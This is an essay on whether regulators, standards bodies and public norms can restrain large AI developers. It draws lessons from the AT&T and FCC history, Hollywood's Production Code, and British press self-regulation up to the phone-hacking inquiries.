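# Can regulators, standards bodies and social norms restrain large AI developers? Evidence from telecoms, media and finance

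## What it means for an institution to restrain a company

Large AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can do many kinds of task, and other firms build them into so many products that nobody can list their uses in advance. Like other companies, large AI developers sometimes find that the profitable choice is not the safe one. A guardrail is an outside constraint that changes what a company does in that situation. (Engineers also use the word for filters inside a model, which are a separate matter.) Laws, technical standards and public expectations can all be guardrails, but a rule against something a company never wanted to do is not one.

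The first reason to doubt that anyone can restrain an AI developer is the amount of money involved. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, 19 November 2026 (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). OpenAI, still privately held, was reportedly raising funds that month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). Ordinary fines are small by comparison. A $1 billion fine would be less than 1 per cent of the more than $107 billion that Anthropic's share sales around the listing brought in (The Korea Times, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The company has also made nearly $900 billion in computing commitments. A firm with bills that large needs revenue soon, so holding back a finished model for safety's sake is expensive.

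The field is also small. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, calls the frontier a "two-horse race" between Anthropic and OpenAI. That is an oversimplification, but the list of leading firms is short on any count. A regulator can watch four companies more easily than four thousand, but it may have only those four to learn from. Parekh also describes insiders who fear what their companies' unreleased models can do. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the fear is reasonable without access to the models. The technology can also change a great deal in the four years that a legislature may spend on one statute. In late 2022 the news was a single surprising chatbot; four years later, Parekh notes, models help to prove theorems and find software flaws faster than people can.

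### Where rules get their force

A regulator is a public body with legal power to set rules for companies, inspect them or punish them. Its power comes from the state's power to coerce, which the economist George Stigler observed in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) is the one resource the state does not share with even its most powerful citizens. But a regulator has only the part of that power that a legislature has given it and the courts have not taken away, and it needs staff and a budget to use it.

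Standards bodies have no such power. They are organisations, often private, that write technical or professional rules, and a company can ignore those rules unless someone else gives it a reason to comply. A law may require compliance with the standard, or a large buyer may refuse goods that fall short of it. A gatekeeper, which controls access to a market or network, may also shut out companies that break the rules. For example, manufacturers have to follow a standard for electrical plugs in a country where shops stock only plugs that meet it, even if no law requires them to.

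A social norm is an expectation that staff, customers, peers or the wider public enforce through reputation, without legal penalty. There is some evidence that this pressure matters to companies. Brent Fisse and John Braithwaite, two scholars of corporate crime, interviewed executives of large companies that had been through public scandals. Few of the companies had suffered serious financial damage, or worried much that they would, but the executives cared deeply about the publicity because they valued the company's good name, and their own, for its own sake. However, what executives say in interviews about their motives is not the best guide to how much profit they would give up to protect a good name.

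In practice, these types of restraint mix. In self-regulation, an industry writes and enforces its own rules, often to avoid a law. Those rules may look like a private standard and rely on professional pride, while the main pressure on the industry is the threat of legislation.

### What the overseer cannot see

All of these institutions have to find out what the company is doing. The gap between what a company knows about its own conduct and what its overseer can find out is called information asymmetry. The company ran the tests, kept the records and employs the people who can interpret them. An overseer can demand reports, send inspectors, or rely on a third-party auditor, an outside firm that checks a company's claims and reports on them. Each method depends on the company at least for access.

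Insiders can tell inspectors about problems they might otherwise miss. In his fieldwork on coal mines and nursing homes, Braithwaite watched managers take the inspector aside, describe a hazard that head office would not pay to fix, and point to the files that proved it. Managers did this for inspectors who were friendly and tried to persuade them, while inspectors who acted like police officers learned little.

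The overseer of a general-purpose AI model knows less about what to look for than a mine inspector, who knows to check for explosive gas. The list of things that could go wrong with the model is incomplete, and the developer has much of the knowledge needed to extend it.

### Regulatory capture

Even an overseer that can see well enough what a company is doing may come to serve that company. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions are steered towards the interest of the industry it oversees and away from the public's. The suspicion goes back at least to 1892, when Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the federal railroad commission. In a letter quoted in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the popular clamour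 for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He expected the commission to lean further towards the railroads' view as it aged.

Stigler turned the suspicion into a theory, although his article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. He argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation, and that the state designs and runs it "primarily" for the industry's benefit. Cash subsidies are an obvious benefit, but they attract newcomers who take a share. An industry gains more if the state keeps out new rivals, holds back substitute products or fixes prices.

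Stigler argued that voters put up with this because objecting is rarely worth their effort. A rule that adds a few dollars to every household's bills may be worth a fortune to the industry, but no single household would find it worth an evening's study. If a politician refuses favours to ten large industries, all ten will work to elect a replacement. Stigler allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but he criticised reformers who lecture commissioners about their duty. He wrote that to get a different commission, one has to change its political support and stop rewarding commissioners for services to the industry.

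His evidence was weaker than his argument. He looked at the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where rail hauls were long (trucks competed poorly over long distances), and where the roads were better. These three factors explained about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The pattern seems to reflect a contest between farmers and railroads, but a state that only wanted to protect its highways would also have allowed heavier trucks on better roads.

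Later writers loosened the theory. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's view that a rule can do good on balance and still favour big firms. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and a large established company can bear the cost more easily than a small inventive one. By the same reasoning, a large AI developer's support for an expensive safety rule would not show whether the rule was good.

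Carpenter and Moss go further and object to Stigler's method of inferring a regulation's purpose from its effects. Almost any regulation leaves somebody better off, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. On their definition, capture happens only "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Someone who alleges it should first give an account of the public interest that others could show to be mistaken, and then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and acted on that intention effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Olney's letter does not meet this standard because it contains only one interested lawyer's prediction.

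The Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the American airline business, shows how hard this standard is to meet. Stigler reported that the board had not allowed one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Carpenter and Moss consider it the American case closest to full proof, but even there they find evidence of the industry's own role elusive.

The other difficulty is identifying the public interest. Engstrom (2013) notes that every claim of capture rests on some idea of what policy would have been without capture, which nobody can observe. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests statutes as one possible benchmark. If an agency departs from what the legislature enacted in a way that benefits the industry, that is some evidence of capture. This benchmark is less useful where the industry helped write the statute or where no statute exists yet.

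Carpenter and Moss admit that their test may miss real cases of capture, and they accept this because they think false alarms are more common. That seems right for a historian judging an agency, but a legislator designing a new one has no reason to wait for proof of intent before guarding against capture.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the industry has weakened a rule, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or the agency replaced. Stigler worried mostly about industries that obtain regulation to shut out rivals. Carpenter and Moss think the recent danger has more often been corrosive capture, in which firms get rules loosened or left unenforced. Cultural capture is a gentler mechanism, in which officials who deal with an industry every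 day adopt its assumptions and vocabulary until they cannot easily imagine another approach. Critics make similar charges about AI policy, and the same standard of proof applies to those charges.

### The enforcement pyramid

An honest and well-informed regulator still has to decide how strictly to enforce the rules. Some scholars thought companies obey only when they fear punishment, while many inspectors thought patient persuasion works better. Braithwaite and the legal scholar Ian Ayres argued that each approach works because of the other.

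Their enforcement pyramid ranks a regulator's responses by severity, and is widest at the bottom because most enforcement happens there. The regulator begins with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the company's licence, and finally revokes it. In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite describes a presumption in favour of the lower steps until they fail, and holds that companies cooperate at the bottom because they can see that the regulator is able to escalate. The regulator should also de-escalate once the company reforms. Braithwaite calls this "contingently tough and forgiving" enforcement in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*.

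Persuasion comes first partly because it is cheap, and partly because people who meant to comply resent being treated as crooks and stop volunteering information. Penalties are also needed because not everyone means to comply. Chester Bowles, who ran price controls in the United States during the Second World War, estimated that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5 per cent would try to evade it. The other 75 per cent would probably obey too, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5 per cent was credible. These are one administrator's round numbers, but if they are roughly right, a few well-chosen punishments might influence many more firms than the ones punished.

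A regulator's intermediate penalties matter as much as its most severe one. A regulator that can only close a company down cannot do so for a small offence, because the public would not accept it, and the company knows this. An agency would have the same problem if its only power over an AI developer were to take a popular model off the market. If the maximum penalty is too low, a rich company can treat it as a running cost. And if penalties do not rise the longer a company delays, it makes sense for the company to keep negotiating and comply late.

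The theory suits a regulator and a company that deal with each other repeatedly, so that the regulator can punish cheating later. It also assumes that the public can survive the first breach, which is reasonable for a nursing home with poor records but less so for a product that might do great harm on its first release. Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite sorted ninety-six Australian agencies by how they enforced the law, and found a group with enormous powers that they almost never used. The data could not show whether those agencies achieved their goals. Braithwaite cites later studies as evidence that the approach works, but he expects businesses to use their money to capture the regulator unless some third party is also involved.

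### Five questions about any constraint

Suppose a city orders every restaurant to record its fridge temperatures twice a day. The rule exists once the council passes it, but for a year the city has no inspectors and most kitchens ignore it. When inspectors arrive, 95% of kitchens start keeping the log, so the city has compliance. But just as many diners fall ill, because some cooks write "4 degrees" without opening the fridge and because most of the illness comes from one supplier's lettuce. Even if fewer diners had fallen ill, the cause might have been a cool summer rather than the log.

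Anyone judging a constraint on a company therefore has to look past the text of the rule, and five questions help:

1. What must the company do? Nobody can show that a firm broke a promise to "act responsibly". A duty to publish a particular test result before a particular date is easier to check, though it may also be easier to satisfy without making anyone safer.
2. Who can see whether it does? If the answer is only the company, the constraint rests on its honesty. An outsider needs access, and enough skill to understand what the access reveals.
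3. What happens if it does not? What counts is the penalty that somebody is likely to impose, set against what the company gains from the breach. The maximum in the statute can be a poor guide to that.
4. Can it leave or rewrite the rule? A company may be free to quit a voluntary scheme, or to move its business under a softer regulator. It may also stay where it is and lobby until the rule suits it.
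5. How long did the constraint last? A company that behaves well for two years after a scandal, and goes back to its old ways once the newspapers lose interest, has been under restraint for two years.

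## AT&T and the Federal Communications Commission, 1934 to 1984

By the 1970s the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) was the largest company in the world, and the United States had been trying to restrain it for sixty years. Its Bell System included local operating companies, which ran the lines into homes and offices; Long Lines, which carried calls between cities; Western Electric, which made the equipment; and Bell Laboratories, which did the research. In 1974 the Bell System had about a million employees and more than 80 per cent of each of the American markets for local service, long-distance service and equipment.

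The early restraint on AT&T was a promise the company made in December 1913, while a federal antitrust suit was pending. Its vice-president, Nathan Kingsbury, wrote to the Attorney General that AT&T would sell its stake in the telegraph firm Western Union, connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines, and stop buying competing telephone companies without federal approval. Under the Kingsbury Commitment, AT&T kept its long-distance network and its equipment factories.

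The Communications Act of 1934 created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to oversee calls between states, while state commissions oversaw local service. The Act required telephone charges to be "just and reasonable". Regulators could not apply that test without knowing what a call cost to provide, and AT&T kept the records of those costs.

AT&T argued that competition would hurt the public. It considered itself a natural monopoly, a business in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. The Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"* explains that the company charged long-distance, city and business customers more than cost so that it could charge local, rural and household customers less. A rival would go after the profitable customers, and the subsidy would collapse. This was a fair description of AT&T's pricing, but it was also an argument against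 allowing any competitor.

### The 1949 lawsuit and the 1956 settlement

In January 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T under the Sherman Act, the main federal law against monopolies. The Bell operating companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, so outside manufacturers had almost nobody to sell to. The department also accused AT&T of refusing to license its patents. It wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing firms.

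That did not happen, and *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) explains why. In 1952 AT&T, with the Defense Department's support, got the lawsuit frozen by arguing that the Korean War effort needed the company. After a new administration took office in 1953, the Attorney General, Herbert Brownell, asked AT&T to suggest concessions that would cause it "no real injury", and AT&T sent a checklist in June 1954. The Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, wrote to Brownell that cutting off Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". The Justice Department eventually accepted a deal broadly like the one AT&T had outlined. AT&T's shares outperformed those of other large companies by about 11 per cent in early 1954, which suggests that investors liked what they heard.

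AT&T and the Justice Department signed a consent decree in January 1956. Under a consent decree, a company accepts duties that a court enforces, usually without admitting fault. AT&T agreed to stay out of every business except telecommunications and to license its patents to any applicant, and it kept Western Electric. The FCC had told the Justice Department that it saw no need to separate the two companies. Stanley Barnes, who oversaw the case, later said that confining AT&T to a regulated business was enough to prevent excessive prices and keep it from excluding other suppliers. This would work only if the regulator did its job. A House subcommittee investigated the settlement and in 1959 called it "devoid of merit".

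### What the free patents changed

Accounts of the patent duty differ because it had two parts. AT&T had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of royalties, except to three large firms that already had sharing agreements with it. It could charge "reasonable" royalties on patents issued after the decree, and the Federal Judicial Center mentions only this part. From the first half of 1955, pending Bell patents began to take longer to issue than comparable ones, which suggests that AT&T was delaying them so that it could charge royalties.

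Watzinger and colleagues used the decree to test whether other inventors build more on a dominant firm's technology once it is free. They matched each of 4,533 Bell patents issued before the lawsuit with other owners' patents from the same year and technical class that had received the same number of citations before 1949. A new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, so later citations by other companies are a measure of follow-on invention. This measure is rough because patent examiners add some citations.

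From 1949 to 1954, the Bell patents and the patents matched to them received citations at the same rate. Between 1955 and 1960, a Bell patent received about 0.135 citations a year from other companies, 17 per cent more than the roughly 0.115 expected from the matched patents. Small newcomers and individual inventors accounted for most of the increase. Their citations of Bell patents rose by 32 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for everyone else.

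Growing interest in Bell's fields probably does not explain the rise in citations. Companies that already had sharing agreements with Bell gained nothing new from the decree, and their citations did not rise.

Almost none of the increase was in telephone equipment, although 42 per cent of the free patents were in that field and the whole lawsuit had been about that industry. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) report the same split in the published version of the study. This is probably because a firm that used a Bell patent in a measuring instrument or a car part could sell the product to anyone, while a telephone maker could sell only to the Bell operating companies, which bought from Western Electric, or to their customers, whose lines AT&T would not connect to another maker's phone. A witness told Congress that permission to make a product was "rather a useless thing" if nobody could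 buy it.

The decree therefore did a lot of good, but mostly by accident and in industries where AT&T did not compete. It is weak evidence that anyone could force AT&T to give up something it wanted to keep.

### Why the Commission could not keep up

With AT&T intact, the FCC had to stop it from shutting out rivals. For decades the Commission relied on what it called "continuous surveillance". In recollections published with Verveer and colleagues, Glen Robinson, a commissioner in the mid-1970s, writes that as better technology made long-distance calls cheaper to carry, AT&T would agree to lower its prices and the Commission would take the credit. The Commission did not formally investigate AT&T's rates and how they were set until the mid-1960s.

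The Commission had few people to regulate AT&T more closely. In 1970 its telephone office, the Common Carrier Bureau, had a Washington staff of 131 and a budget of about $2.6 million. State regulators were often weaker. Robinson found that around 1969 Minnesota had three people to regulate its local Bell company: a secretary, an accountant, and someone who read the company's annual reports and other published material. The commissioners also gave telephones little attention. Newspapers covered their decisions about television but ignored those about telephone rates, so a trivial broadcasting dispute could push all but the most important telephone matters off the weekly agenda.

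The bureau also depended on AT&T for its facts. The two men who ran it for most of the period between 1963 and 1978 both testified when the government took AT&T to court again. The judge, Harold Greene, summarised their evidence in a later ruling, *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1987). Bernard Strassburg, chief until 1973, said that the Commission had a limited budget, relied largely on the Bell System for technical information, and had very little expertise to check what the company told it. Walter Hinchman, chief from 1974 to 1978, did not feel that the bureau had been "at all effective" in controlling competitive practices.

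AT&T's accounts were a harder problem, which extra staff might not have solved. The same cables, exchanges and engineers served both its monopoly services and those that faced competition. If AT&T offered companies a private line between two cities at a price that a new competitor could not match, it might have been more efficient. Or it might have charged some of the line's cost to household service, where customers had no alternative and regulators would let it recover the money. To tell which, the Commission had to decide how much of a shared cable's cost to assign to each service, which no measurement could settle.

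The division of the shared network's fixed costs between interstate and other calls was partly political. Robinson reports that by 1982, 27 per cent of these costs were assigned to interstate calls, up from 5 per cent in 1952. Those calls' share of use had risen only from about 3 per cent to 7 per cent. State regulators liked the arrangement because it kept local bills down. William Melody, an expert witness for the government, testified that the FCC had worked on the problem of hidden subsidies for fifteen years without managing to set standards and apply them.

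Greene concluded that the Commission could not, and never could, enforce the law effectively against AT&T. He reached this view after the government had presented its case, and a settlement ended the trial before AT&T had finished presenting its own. The government had also called its experts to show that regulation had failed. Strassburg and Hinchman are better witnesses because they were describing their own record.

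The FCC sometimes took AT&T's side, but this does not show that AT&T had captured it. The test proposed by Carpenter and Moss requires evidence that AT&T intended and caused the decisions in its favour. An agency can fail the public without being captured if it cannot check what a company tells it. In 1969 the Commission let a new company, MCI, into the private-line business, although AT&T wanted no competition at all. In the 1970s it refused to let MCI sell ordinary long-distance calls, and a federal appeals court had to overrule it twice before MCI could compete in that market.

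### The protective coupler

AT&T had long forbidden customers to connect equipment to its telephone network unless Western Electric had made it. In 1968 the FCC struck down the ban in a case about the Carterfone, an outside company's device for linking two-way radios to the network. Customers could then buy phones from other manufacturers.

AT&T argued that badly made equipment could send the wrong voltages or signals down the line, disrupt other people's calls and endanger repair workers. It therefore let customers attach rival phones only if they put a protective coupler, supplied by AT&T, between the phone and the line. Rival manufacturers now had to persuade customers to take extra hardware from their main competitor, and several companies complained that AT&T was slow to deliver it. Although the ban had ended, AT&T could still influence how many rival phones reached the network and how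 fast.

To overrule AT&T, the Commission had to know whether the coupler was necessary, but the engineers who knew most about the network worked for AT&T. Greene lists the usefulness of such devices among the things regulators had been unable to determine.

The FCC eventually addressed the hazard without leaving AT&T in control of the remedy. It set technical standards for equipment, and customers could directly connect any phone that its manufacturer had registered as meeting them. According to the Federal Judicial Center, registration had made the couplers unnecessary by 1979, about eleven years after the Carterfone decision.

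A faulty device can cause trouble on a shared network, so AT&T did not necessarily invent the danger. The registration scheme still guarded against it. But AT&T had chosen a safeguard that burdened its competitors and not Western Electric, although other safeguards were available. A regulator that lacks the expertise to judge a safety claim can still ask whether someone other than the company could run the safety checks.

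### The 1974 lawsuit and the argument from national security

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in November 1974. By then it had given up on regulation as a remedy, and it asked the court to separate both Western Electric and the local operating companies from AT&T. Its main argument was that AT&T could use its local lines to exclude competitors from long-distance service and telephone equipment, because every long-distance call began and ended on a local line and every telephone had to connect to one. Lawyers call such a facility a bottleneck. Disputes over jurisdiction and access to documents delayed the trial until January 1981.

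Within days the Reagan administration took office, and many of its senior members opposed the case, including Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense. AT&T's lawyers put into evidence a Defense Department paper asserting that a break-up would threaten the country's defence communications and harm national security. Commerce officials said the country needed an intact AT&T to compete with Japan. A task force from several Cabinet departments, but not the Justice Department, formally recommended that the President drop the case.

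The Defense Department had reason to care about AT&T. Bell Laboratories helped develop the radar and enciphering machines that the Allies used in the Second World War, and AT&T later ran Sandia, one of the main nuclear weapons laboratories. But the same reasoning would protect any company that makes itself useful enough to the military, whatever it does to competitors or customers. The argument also holds only if the government could not buy what it needs from several separate firms. People now make national-security arguments for sparing AI developers too.

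The argument had helped to save Western Electric in the 1950s. It failed in 1981, partly because of who was in office. William Baxter, a law professor who now headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, promised to litigate "to the eyeballs". The Attorney General backed him, mainly because he resented other departments' interference in his own. In *Questions and Answers with the Three Major Figures of Divestiture*, AT&T's chairman, Charles Brown, recalled that Baxter was the only person in the federal government who could sign an agreement and make it stick. With a different antitrust chief, the second lawsuit might well have ended like the first.

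In September 1981 Greene refused to dismiss the case, and wrote that the government's evidence showed violations over a long period. AT&T's hopes of a more favourable solution from Congress also faded that autumn. On 8 January 1982 it agreed to give up the local operating companies, which became seven regional firms known as the Baby Bells. The decree required them to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their lines, and barred them from making equipment and from selling long-distance or information services. AT&T kept Long Lines, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories, and was no longer bound by the 1956 ban on other businesses. The break-up took effect on 1 January 1984.

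Baxter wanted to remove the motive for the abuse. A local company that made no telephones would have no reason to prefer Western Electric's, and AT&T could not block a rival's calls on lines it no longer owned. Nobody would have to prove which service had paid for which cable.

### What changed after 1984

The former Bell companies began to buy more of their equipment from other suppliers. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) cites figures showing that Western Electric's share of their equipment purchases fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986. Over roughly the same years, the number of companies making telephone equipment grew from 259 to 403.

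Watzinger and Schnitzer compared patenting in technologies where Bell had been active with patenting in similar technologies where it had not. After the break-up, patenting in Bell's fields grew by 19 per cent more than in the similar ones (95 per cent confidence interval: 7 to 31 per cent). The free patents of 1956 had produced almost nothing in this industry. Bell's own patents fell by about a quarter, as many people had feared, but the number of its most important ones did not fall. Some of the growth might have come anyway, because the FCC and the courts had been opening the market since the late 1960s. But the sharp change after 1982 and a jump in the industry's research spending both suggest that the break-up had an effect of its own.

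AT&T had sometimes kept inventions off the market. Schnitzer and Watzinger (2023), in *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T*, report that Bell Laboratories developed an answering machine in 1934. Managers withheld it because they thought it would reduce demand for telephone calls.

Only the lawsuit made AT&T accept the break-up, though the company made a good bargain given that it was probably going to lose. Most newspapers at the time reported the settlement as AT&T's victory, since it had kept its most profitable businesses, shed its least profitable ones and gained entry to the computer market. But when the company's general counsel asked Baxter in April 1981 what it would take to settle, Baxter told him to spin off all the local companies. As Baxter remembered it, the lawyer laughed and said he would not even raise the idea with his management. Brown later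 called the break-up the "least worst" of AT&T's choices.

The break-up left many households paying more for telephone service. Brown had predicted that local rates would rise by 8 to 10 per cent a year for four or five years, and he says they rose by about that much. Long-distance rates fell sharply, as he had also predicted. Much of this came from ending the old subsidy, so people who made many long-distance calls gained at the expense of those who mostly made local calls. Customers also reported being less satisfied with their service in the years that followed.

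The need for a regulator did not go away either. The Common Carrier Bureau had 297 Washington staff by 1989, more than twice as many as in 1970. Greene became a second regulator. His court issued more than forty opinions on the decree between July 1983 and June 1990, many of them on requests from the Baby Bells to enter businesses that the decree closed to them. Baxter criticized Greene for being willing to hear these requests, which he thought encouraged the companies to keep asking instead of building equal connections for others. The Justice Department also changed sides. According to Philip Verveer, writing in the same collection as Robinson, the department "virtually abandoned the decree within three years of divestiture". Greene mostly kept the restrictions in place, reasoning that the Baby Bells still controlled the local lines.

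### The 1996 Act and the mergers

Congress replaced the decree with the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Local telephone companies could enter the long-distance and video markets, and cable companies could sell telephone service. In return, the established companies had to open their networks to competitors. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) argues that this was the right approach. Congress left open which technology would win and told the FCC to look for chokepoints, where control of one facility lets its owner keep others out. The FCC implemented the law through more than a hundred rulemakings and other actions.

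The Act's results were less impressive than its design. Brookings concedes that "scale won". SBC, one of the Baby Bells, bought two of the others, then bought AT&T for $16 billion in 2005 and took its name. The following year it bought BellSouth, another Baby Bell. Other former Bell companies became Verizon, which bought MCI. Local cable operators also merged into a few national companies. The Brookings case therefore mainly supports aiming at chokepoints, and it offers little evidence that the Act kept them open.

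Still, the mergers did not rebuild the old Bell System. AT&T had spun off its equipment business in 1996, so it no longer owned a telephone factory when SBC bought it. The new AT&T also had a large rival in Verizon, and cable and mobile networks gave many customers another way to call. The separation of local from long-distance service lasted about two decades at most. The right to connect another company's telephone, which the FCC established in 1968 and made workable about a decade later, remained in force after the decree and the company it was meant to restrain were gone.

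## Film studios and newspapers that policed themselves

American film studios and British newspapers had no national regulator like the FCC. Each industry wrote its own code of conduct and paid its own staff to apply it. For about twenty years, Hollywood's Production Code restricted what almost every American film could show. The British newspapers' code did not stop the country's best-selling Sunday paper from using hacked voicemail messages.

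### A code the studios ignored

In 1922 the large studios formed a trade association and hired Will Hays, a former postmaster general, to run it. They had good reason to fear government censorship. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1915 that showing films was a business and that free-speech protection did not cover it. Several states and many cities had censors who could cut or ban a film, and a national censor was a real possibility.

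The association adopted the Production Code in 1930. Its main drafters were a Jesuit priest, Daniel Lord, and a Catholic publisher of film trade papers, Martin Quigley. The code barred films from putting the audience's sympathy on the side of crime or sin, and set detailed rules on sex, drugs, profanity and religion.

For four years the studios mostly ignored the Production Code. Hays's staff read scripts and asked for changes, but a studio that objected could appeal to a panel of producers from other studios, who might soon want the same favour. The studios were also losing audiences to the Depression, and films about sex and gangsters sold tickets. Paramount was insolvent in 1933 when Mae West's comedies made it a great deal of money.

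### The seal, the cinemas and the boycott

In 1934 the Archbishop of Cincinnati founded the Legion of Decency, whose members pledged to stay away from indecent films. The United States had about twenty million Catholics, and some Protestants also supported the campaign. In Philadelphia the cardinal told Catholics to avoid cinemas altogether, and by some reports cinema takings in the city fell by about 40 per cent.

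The studios gave in that summer and set up the Production Code Administration under Joseph Breen, a Catholic journalist. From July 1934 every film that a member released needed the office's seal of approval, and members faced a $25,000 fine for releasing a film without it. Appeals now went to the association's board in New York instead of to fellow producers in Hollywood, and the company heads there had to think about boycotts and nervous bankers.

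The fine was small compared with a major film's budget, so it probably had little effect by itself. Access to cinemas mattered more, because the five largest studios owned cinema chains, which would not show a film without a seal. These studios had interests in only about one in six American cinemas, but in at least 70 per cent of the first-run cinemas in cities of more than 100,000 people. New films opened in first-run cinemas and earned much of their money there. An unsealed film could still play elsewhere, but an expensive one would struggle to recover its cost.

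Breen's office could also see all the material it had to judge. Its staff read the script before filming, when changes were cheap, and then watched the finished film.

The arrangement suited the studios in some ways, since one set of private cuts cost less than dozens of official ones and independent producers struggled when cinemas were closed to them. But a studio could often have made more money by breaking the code while its rivals kept to it, and from 1934 studios rarely tried.

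### What the code kept off the screen

The code banned romance between Black and white characters until 1956. It also banned "sex perversion", which in practice meant any open reference to homosexuality. In Lillian Hellman's play *The Children's Hour*, a pupil accuses two teachers of being lovers. For the film version, *These Three* (1936), the studio changed the accusation to an affair between one teacher and the other's fiancé.

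The code also constrained political films. It required films to treat other nations' people and institutions fairly, and in the 1930s Breen used this rule to discourage films critical of Nazi Germany. In 1936 MGM shelved a film of *It Can't Happen Here*, Sinclair Lewis's novel about an American dictatorship, after Breen warned that the material was dangerous. MGM also had foreign sales to protect, so his warning may not have been decisive.

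When studios wanted to re-release films from before 1934, Breen's office demanded cuts, and some of the damage was permanent because the studios cut the original negatives. Audiences had no say in these decisions, and a private association had no constitutional duty to respect free speech. A code can bind companies tightly and still serve the people who threatened the boycott better than it serves the public.

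### How the code lost its hold

The government broke the studios' hold on cinemas for reasons that had little to do with censorship. Independent cinema owners had complained that the studios forced them to rent films in bundles and kept the best films for their own chains. In *United States v. Paramount Pictures* (1948) the Supreme Court found that the studios had violated antitrust law, and over the next decade the five largest sold their cinemas. Like the later AT&T break-up, the decision opened a market by taking a bottleneck away from its owners. The studios' control of cinemas had also been the main means of enforcing the code.

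Cinema owners could now choose films for themselves, and television was taking their customers. In 1953 United Artists, which owned no cinema chain, released Otto Preminger's *The Moon Is Blue*, a comedy about seduction, without a seal. It made a healthy profit. Two years later United Artists left the association so it could release Preminger's film about heroin addiction, *The Man with the Golden Arm*. The association then relaxed its rule on drugs.

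The courts were meanwhile removing the studios' other reason to obey Breen's office, which was to keep official censors away. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment protected films, after New York had banned an Italian film as sacrilegious. The ruling limited only government censors, but each defeat for them gave the studios less reason to accept a private code. By 1966 MGM, once central to the system, was using a subsidiary to release *Blow-Up* without a seal. Two years later the association replaced the code with age ratings.

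### Britain's last chances

British newspapers set up their first self-regulator, the General Council of the Press, in 1953. A royal commission had recommended one in 1949, but the owners acted only when a member of Parliament introduced a bill to create one by law. Complaints about the weakness of the body, by then called the Press Council, led to another inquiry, chaired by David Calcutt. In 1990 the inquiry gave the industry eighteen months to prove that self-regulation could work. The newspapers replaced the Press Council with the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) in 1991. Calcutt reviewed the PCC in 1993 and called for a tribunal with legal powers, but the government did not create one.

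An article in The Political Quarterly describes press regulation as a cycle in which successive inquiries recommended a more powerful and independent regulator, but the resulting system still relied on self-regulation each time. By the 2000s, editors had been told several times that they were on their last chance.

### The phone-hacking inquiries

In January 2007 a court jailed Clive Goodman, the royal editor of the *News of the World*, and Glenn Mulcaire, a private investigator, for intercepting voicemail messages. The paper said that no other journalist there had known. The PCC held an inquiry and reported no evidence of a wider conspiracy, but it did not interview Andy Coulson, who had been the editor at the time and had since resigned. *The Press Complaints Commission and its Effectiveness*, from the Leveson Inquiry, a later judge-led public inquiry into the press, quotes a letter that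 the PCC's chairman wrote in November 2007 to the head of the newspapers' funding body. He was pleased that the report had been well received, "effectively killing the case as an issue in Westminster and Whitehall".

In July 2009 the *Guardian* reported that the *News of the World*'s publisher had paid more than £1 million to settle cases that could have exposed more hacking. The *Guardian* reporter, Nick Davies, gave a parliamentary committee an email that a junior *News of the World* reporter had sent to Mulcaire. The email contained a transcript of voicemail messages and the words "this is for Neville", and the *News of the World*'s chief reporter was Neville Thurlbeck.

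The PCC opened a second inquiry. The *Guardian*'s editor suggested that it ask the publisher for its documents and question Coulson and the reporters. The PCC had no power to demand documents, and it did not ask for them. It sent written questions to the new editor, Colin Myler, and so relied on the honesty of a newspaper it suspected had misled it. Myler replied that internal searches had found nobody else involved.

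The Press Complaints Commission's *PCC report on phone message tapping allegations* (2009) concluded that there was "no new evidence" of hacking by anyone else and that the *Guardian*'s stories "did not quite live up to the dramatic billing they were initially given". Senior police officers had made the same mistake, saying publicly that there were only a handful of victims. But the PCC could have said that it lacked the means to investigate, and it cleared the *News of the World* instead. David Cameron, the Conservative leader, later said he had relied partly on the PCC's reports when he hired Coulson. In 2014 a jury convicted Coulson of conspiring to hack phones.

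The 2009 report also contains some evidence about what does restrain journalists. An official at the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law, told the PCC that journalists seemed to be buying far less illegally obtained personal information. His evidence was mainly a fall in complaints, and he acknowledged that journalists might have found other improper methods. He gave the PCC some of the credit, but he first mentioned the threat of imprisonment and the convictions of private investigators. In 2007 the PCC had argued against prison sentences for this offence.

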